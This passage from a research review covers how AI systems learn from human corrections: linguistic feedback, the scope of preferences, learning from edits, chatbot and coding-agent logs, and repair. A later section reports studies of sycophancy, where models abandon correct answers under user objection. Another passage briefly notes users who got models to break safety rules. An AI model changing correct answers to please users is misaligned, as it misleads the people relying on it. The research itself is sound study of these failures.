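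The experiment measured how well the robots learned, not whether operators made fewer corrections based on a wrong prediction. A short preview would prevent only some of these corrections. If the coffee arm were two seconds from starting its descent, the person at the table would see a trail of points leading straight past them and would have even more reason to push.

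## Corrections in words: experiments and usage logs

A person can use words to name the feature they care about. Someone who tells the coffee robot "lower, and never mind the tilt" makes clear that the correction is about height, whereas the learning rules for pushes could only estimate which feature the person meant. It is less clear whether words also specify where else the correction applies.

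### Praise, instructions and descriptions

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) sorts teaching language by what it refers to. Evaluative feedback, such as "good job", refers to what the learner has just done. Imperative feedback, such as "you should have gone to the living room", refers to something the learner could have done instead. Descriptive feedback, such as "I think yellow is bad", refers directly to a feature.

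Their learner gives each message a sentiment score, works out which features the message refers to, and looks for weights that would explain the score:

sentiment ≈ sum of (each feature's share of the message × its weight)

Suppose a learner in a collecting game has picked up three pink squares and two yellow circles, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores +17. The learner has to spread the credit over everything it picked up. With the settings in the paper, its estimates rise from 0 to about 19 for pink squares and 13 for yellow circles, even if the teacher thought the circles were a mistake. "The light-blue squares are high valued" scores +13 and changes only the estimate for light-blue squares. After an instruction such as "top left would have been better", the learner spreads the credit over every object in that corner.

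To see which forms people use, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs play ten rounds of this game online. In each pair, a learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes without seeing what they were worth. A teacher, who could see the values, sent chat messages afterwards. Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%, probably because it was easier to say what was valuable than to spell out the best route. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to evaluations as their learners improved.

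Another 148 people then taught artificial learners. A literal learner, which used only the explicit content of each message, averaged 34.7% of the best possible score. A "pragmatic" learner also assumed that a bare phrase like "pink circles" is a recommendation and that features the teacher doesn't mention are less valuable. It reached 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

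In a separate test, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% after learning from descriptions alone, 50.4% from evaluations and 31.7% from instructions. The literal learner scored 40.6% from the same descriptions. Much of what a description taught therefore depended on what the teacher had left unsaid. Relying on this is risky outside a simple game, because people may leave out things that matter, as they did when teaching Merker and colleagues' robot arm.

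The game also made it easy to tell how widely a correction applied, because each teacher's values stayed the same in every round. Sumers and colleagues give a harder example, in which someone tells a household robot, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen." They suggest that the robot should avoid being there at the same time as the person, but the person might want it to stay out of the kitchen altogether. The description identifies the feature but doesn't specify the situations it applies to.

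### Feedback that spreads too far

Language models can get the scope of a correction wrong even when the person states it. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who doesn't want emojis in emails to their boss. A model given this instruction may also drop emojis from messages to the user's friends.

The C3PO method turns one sentence of feedback into training data. Suppose the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. GPT-4 first writes prompts the feedback applies to, such as a request for a basic queue in Python. It then writes near-scope prompts, which look related but fall outside the rule, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The third set contains unrelated prompts from an existing collection, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

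The model answers all of these prompts as it normally would, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training combines three terms:

loss = preference loss (in-scope) + λ₁ × copying loss (unrelated) + λ₂ × copying loss (near-scope)

The first term trains the model to prefer its revised answers to its original ones. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its original answers everywhere else.

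Stephan and colleagues tested this on a small model, Mistral-7B, with 100 pieces of feedback:

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Copying the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Copying the revised answers, and the original ones elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
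| Preference training without the two copying terms | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Most methods that reduced unwanted changes also made the model worse at following the feedback where it applied. C3PO balanced the two best. A stricter version, designed to preserve the model's full range of likely answers to other prompts, followed the feedback less well, so some freedom to change seems to help.

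However, every piece of feedback in this test was meant for particular contexts, and GPT-4 decided which prompts fell within those contexts, in both training and testing. If a user just says "no emojis" after reading a draft addressed to their boss, C3PO would train the model on GPT-4's guess about the scope of that feedback.

### Remembered preferences

Much of the work from 2026 deals with preferences that an assistant stores as text and looks up later. This avoids retraining the model, but the assistant still has to decide when each preference applies. *PairPref* (2026) tests this with pairs of situations that concern the same topic, where a stored preference should guide the answer in one and not in the other. With 16 stored memories and multiple-choice answers, the results for three models were:

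| | Used the preference when it applied | Used it when it didn't | Got both situations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% |

These models can distinguish the two situations much of the time without special training. But when they wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, they often used the preference in both. Filtering memories by topic wouldn't fix this, because both situations were about the same topic, and a relevance filter marked the preference as relevant to both in 98.6% of pairs.

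*PersEvalBench* (2026) includes examples of such mistakes. One user refuses to see tribute acts at concerts, and the assistant cites this as a reason to choose the original branch of a restaurant. Another would prefer a female practitioner "if possible", and the assistant treats this as the main criterion in an urgent search for a dermatologist. The second user did indicate how much the preference mattered, but that information was lost when the preference was stored or used.

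*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) treats whether to apply or suppress each stored preference as a separate decision the assistant must make before answering. That seems right, but a model that suppresses preferences too readily will ignore some it should apply. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models were worse at extending a preference to a new situation where the same reason applied than at following the original preference when it came up again. Reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped, but it didn't close the gap for the GPT-5 models.

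### Learning from edits

People often correct a draft by changing the text without comment. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) assume that each edit reflects a hidden preference that depends on the context. The same person may want an informal tone for family and a formal one for colleagues.

When the user edits a draft, the CIPHER method uses a language model to describe a preference that would explain the change. It stores this description with a numerical representation of the source document. For each new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions, and adds the result to the prompt. If the user barely changes a draft, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used. Otherwise, the lack of edits would lead the language model to describe the user as having no preference.

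Gao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 playing the user over 200 documents. The simulated user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, a question-and-answer format for film reviews, and so on. CIPHER could see the documents but not where they came from. The table gives the total amount of editing, counted in tokens (words or parts of words):

| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
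| One preference for all documents, updated after each edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, using the five most similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference for each document | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, learning a single general preference was worse than learning nothing. This measures the harm of the wrong scope about as directly as possible, since both cases used edits as the same kind of evidence and differed only in the range of documents the edits affected.

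How widely CIPHER applies a preference depends on how it represents documents, as it does for robots that learn from labels, and it applied some preferences to the wrong kind of document. For abstracts of research papers, the simulated user wanted something like a tweet, with emojis. By the 20th document, CIPHER had learned to include emojis but had also added bullet points, which the user wanted for Wikipedia pages. The bullet points were still there at the 193rd document.

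Three people later edited a sample of summaries by hand. They left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written with the true preference. But they were following preferences the researchers had given them, and real edits have other causes. For example, someone who corrects a wrong date is fixing one error, but CIPHER would still try to infer a preference from the edit.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats the same edit as an example to copy, as evidence that the new text is better than the old, or as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. The second interpretation is the safest when the person editing was in a hurry, because they may have fixed only the worst paragraph without endorsing the rest.

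### What people say to chatbots

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for corrections in two collections of real conversations. In LMSYS, people mostly tried out and compared models. In WildChat, they had free access to GPT models for everyday tasks. Liu and colleagues used four categories of negative feedback from earlier research. The user may rephrase the request, point out that the answer is wrong, point out the error and say how to fix it, or ask for something that was missing.

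Researchers labelled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat ones, and very little of the feedback was positive. These rates overstate how often people correct chatbots in general. The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback, and all the conversations had at least two messages from the user, which excludes people who left after the first answer.

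Finding feedback automatically is also difficult. GPT-4o-mini, which Liu and colleagues used for this, detected only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations. Praise can be a bad guide to quality. In LMSYS, some of it came from people who had got a model to break its safety rules and were encouraging it to continue.

To test whether complaints are useful for training, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to old prompts and trained two smaller models on those answers. Some of the answers took the user's complaint into account. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat prompts. MT-Bench has short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer and harder ones from real users.

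| New answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To the same prompts, using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. This looks like over-generalisation again. If one user asks for more detail and the model learns to answer the original question in more detail, it will do the same for everyone who asks something similar.

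*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear gains from training on real conversations, in contrast to these mixed results. Its method also uses each person's conversation history, and the gains are at the level of individual users. This could explain the different results if many corrections are about what one person wants, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

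A correction may also concern only part of an answer. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, the model says yes and adds a sentence, and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The method compares how likely the model finds each token of its answer with and without the complaint:

signal = log(probability given the complaint) − log(probability without it)

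If the start of the extra sentence had a probability of 50% before the complaint and 5% after it, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes that continuation less likely. The word "yes" was fine, so its probability should change little. The model infers from the complaint which part was wrong, so no person has to mark it, but if the model misinterprets the complaint, it will also train on that mistake.

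### Correcting coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands for a developer, and their logs contain many corrections. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to share them. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or about half when counting the times they stopped the agent mid-task.

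That rate depends on what counts as pushback. Baumann and colleagues include messages that supply missing information. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) excludes messages that supply information the agent couldn't have had, because the developer isn't reacting against the agent's work. An agent that learned from every such message as if it were criticism would treat reasonable work as faulty.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what the pushback was about. From 20,574 sessions, they extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a problem. In 38% of episodes, the agent had broken a constraint that the developer had already stated. These corrections tell the agent little about what the developer wants that it hadn't heard before. In 27%, it had misread the request, often because the developer had left something out. One agent, for example,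 took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. (An episode could have more than one problem.)

People may leave a preference out of a request because they haven't thought about it yet. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and named the brand they wanted only when they saw it choosing another. Others took over before anything had gone wrong because the agent had failed at the same task earlier, so they were partly predicting that it would fail again.

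Developers also object to plans. In the SWE-chat data, the step where an agent finishes planning and is ready to start makes up only 0.1% of its actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Like the operators who used PHIL's preview, these developers had seen what they were rejecting.

A few developers change their minds. Baumann and colleagues describe one who first wanted to hide a command and later decided to remove it. The agent's first attempt wasn't wrong at the time, so a learner that penalised it afterwards would learn something false.

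### Corrections kept as rules

Developers often have to repeat themselves. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, the chance of a problem was 52% if the previous session in the same project had one, and 34% if it hadn't. One obvious remedy is to save each correction as a lasting instruction.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, found that saving corrections isn't enough to ensure that models follow them. They built 19 coding tasks from real cases in which an agent had gone against a user's correction, and checked whether six models followed the users' preferences. The models satisfied 31.6% of the checks with no access to past corrections, 42.5% with a memory system that retrieved them, and 55.0% when shown all the rules. Showing only the relevant rules made no real difference (54.0%). Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to follow it.

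The best result, 70.1%, came from rules that specified when they applied and what would break them, combined with a checker that tested the agent's work. Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, writes such rules from users' corrections. It first decides whether a correction should last and, if so, whether it covers one project or every task. It doesn't save instructions meant for a single task, and it keeps a rule inactive while its meaning or scope is unclear. The user's latest instruction always takes priority over a saved rule.

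In tests on new tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, TellOnce cut preference violations from 100% without memory to 39% on one benchmark, and from 56% to 13% on another, while task scores stayed about the same. Leaving an unclear rule inactive is sensibly cautious, because the user usually just has to repeat the correction. But the tests used simulated users whose written profiles listed the conditions and exceptions for each preference. A real developer who says "clean up the temporary files" may never have considered whether that includes other projects.

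### When a correction changes the question

Some corrections concern the request rather than the answer, as in third-position repair, where a speaker clears up a listener's misunderstanding. Suppose a user asks for a shorter summary and the assistant cuts the last section. The user says, "No, I meant shorter sentences." The assistant should restore the section and shorten the sentences throughout. If it treats the message as a new instruction about the current draft, it will shorten the sentences but leave the section out.

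In *No that's not what I meant*, Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues (2023) collected repairs of this kind in question answering. The GPT-3 models of the time handled them poorly but improved significantly after exposure to the examples. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024) extends the problem to models that work with both images and text, using a block-moving task. The model must revise its interpretation of the original instruction before it can identify the right block or location.

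These scores are too old to be strong evidence about current models, but deciding what to undo is still difficult. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) gives an assistant three options after a user rejects its answer: keep what it has concluded so far, drop one conclusion, or use a turn to check that conclusion with the user. The assistant needs to drop enough to remove the mistake without making the user repeat things that were right.

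Sometimes a user corrects an agent without explaining the mistake. In one SWE-chat session, a developer asked an agent to update a README file, and the agent started running installation commands. The developer stopped it and sent the same request again, word for word. The wording adds nothing new, so the agent has to learn from the repetition.

### Objections to a right answer

The opposite mistake is to change an answer that was right. A user who says "no, shorter" is the authority on what they want, but a user who says "no, that's the wrong date" may be mistaken, so the objection is primarily evidence of what they believe.

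How much such an objection should count depends on how sure the model was. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After an objection, a model that was 95% sure of its answer should still be 76% sure and keep it, while a model that was 70% sure should drop to 28% and reconsider.

Current models don't seem to weigh objections this way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. When the user's objection named another answer, most models that had been through post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Abandoning a stated answer under objection was largely absent before post-training but appeared in every version after it. The models already deferred to claims in a prompt before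 post-training, so the two habits have different origins.

Newer commercial models have related problems. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns and found that they were often sycophantic. Sycophancy here includes more than giving up right answers. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced it in all eight, but also made them more likely to fail users who needed some warmth.

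Training a model never to give way would be just as bad. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive changes, where a right answer becomes wrong, from progressive changes, where a wrong answer becomes right. A model that ignored all objections would make no regressive changes, but it would also never accept a valid correction. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) adds that counting only whether a model changes its answer leaves out how it responds. A model that keeps its answer and apologises for doing so gets the same score as one that keeps its answer and explains why, although the explanation gives a mistaken user a much better chance of noticing the error.

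### What the logs leave out

Logs record what people typed, and people rarely type how broadly they want a correction to apply. When researchers label a stored preference as applicable or not, they are usually judging what a reasonable user would want. The next session may offer a clue if the user repeats the correction or complains that the assistant applied it in the wrong place, but if the user doesn't notice either mistake, the log won't contain that clue.

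Many dissatisfied users don't correct the system. Tang and colleagues point out that developers often fix small mistakes themselves without telling the agent, so faulty code is probably more common than it appears in the logs. They could see how only 9% of episodes ended. In most of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, but this doesn't show that objecting usually works, because the outcomes of the other 91% are unknown.

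SWE-chat has a larger gap because it omits sessions in which the developer threw away all of the agent's work. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if the omitted sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 59.

Shopping logs can capture some of these people. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses conversations that didn't end in a purchase as well as those that did, and has a category for users who change the subject or give up. But its method can't distinguish users who left because the suggestions were bad from those who left for unrelated reasons. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) more carefully classes silence, moving on without comment and settling for an imperfect answer as unclear, and gives them no score.

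An assistant could learn more about a correction's scope by asking, "Always, or just this time?" But in the SWE-chat sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification of any kind in only about 3% of turns.
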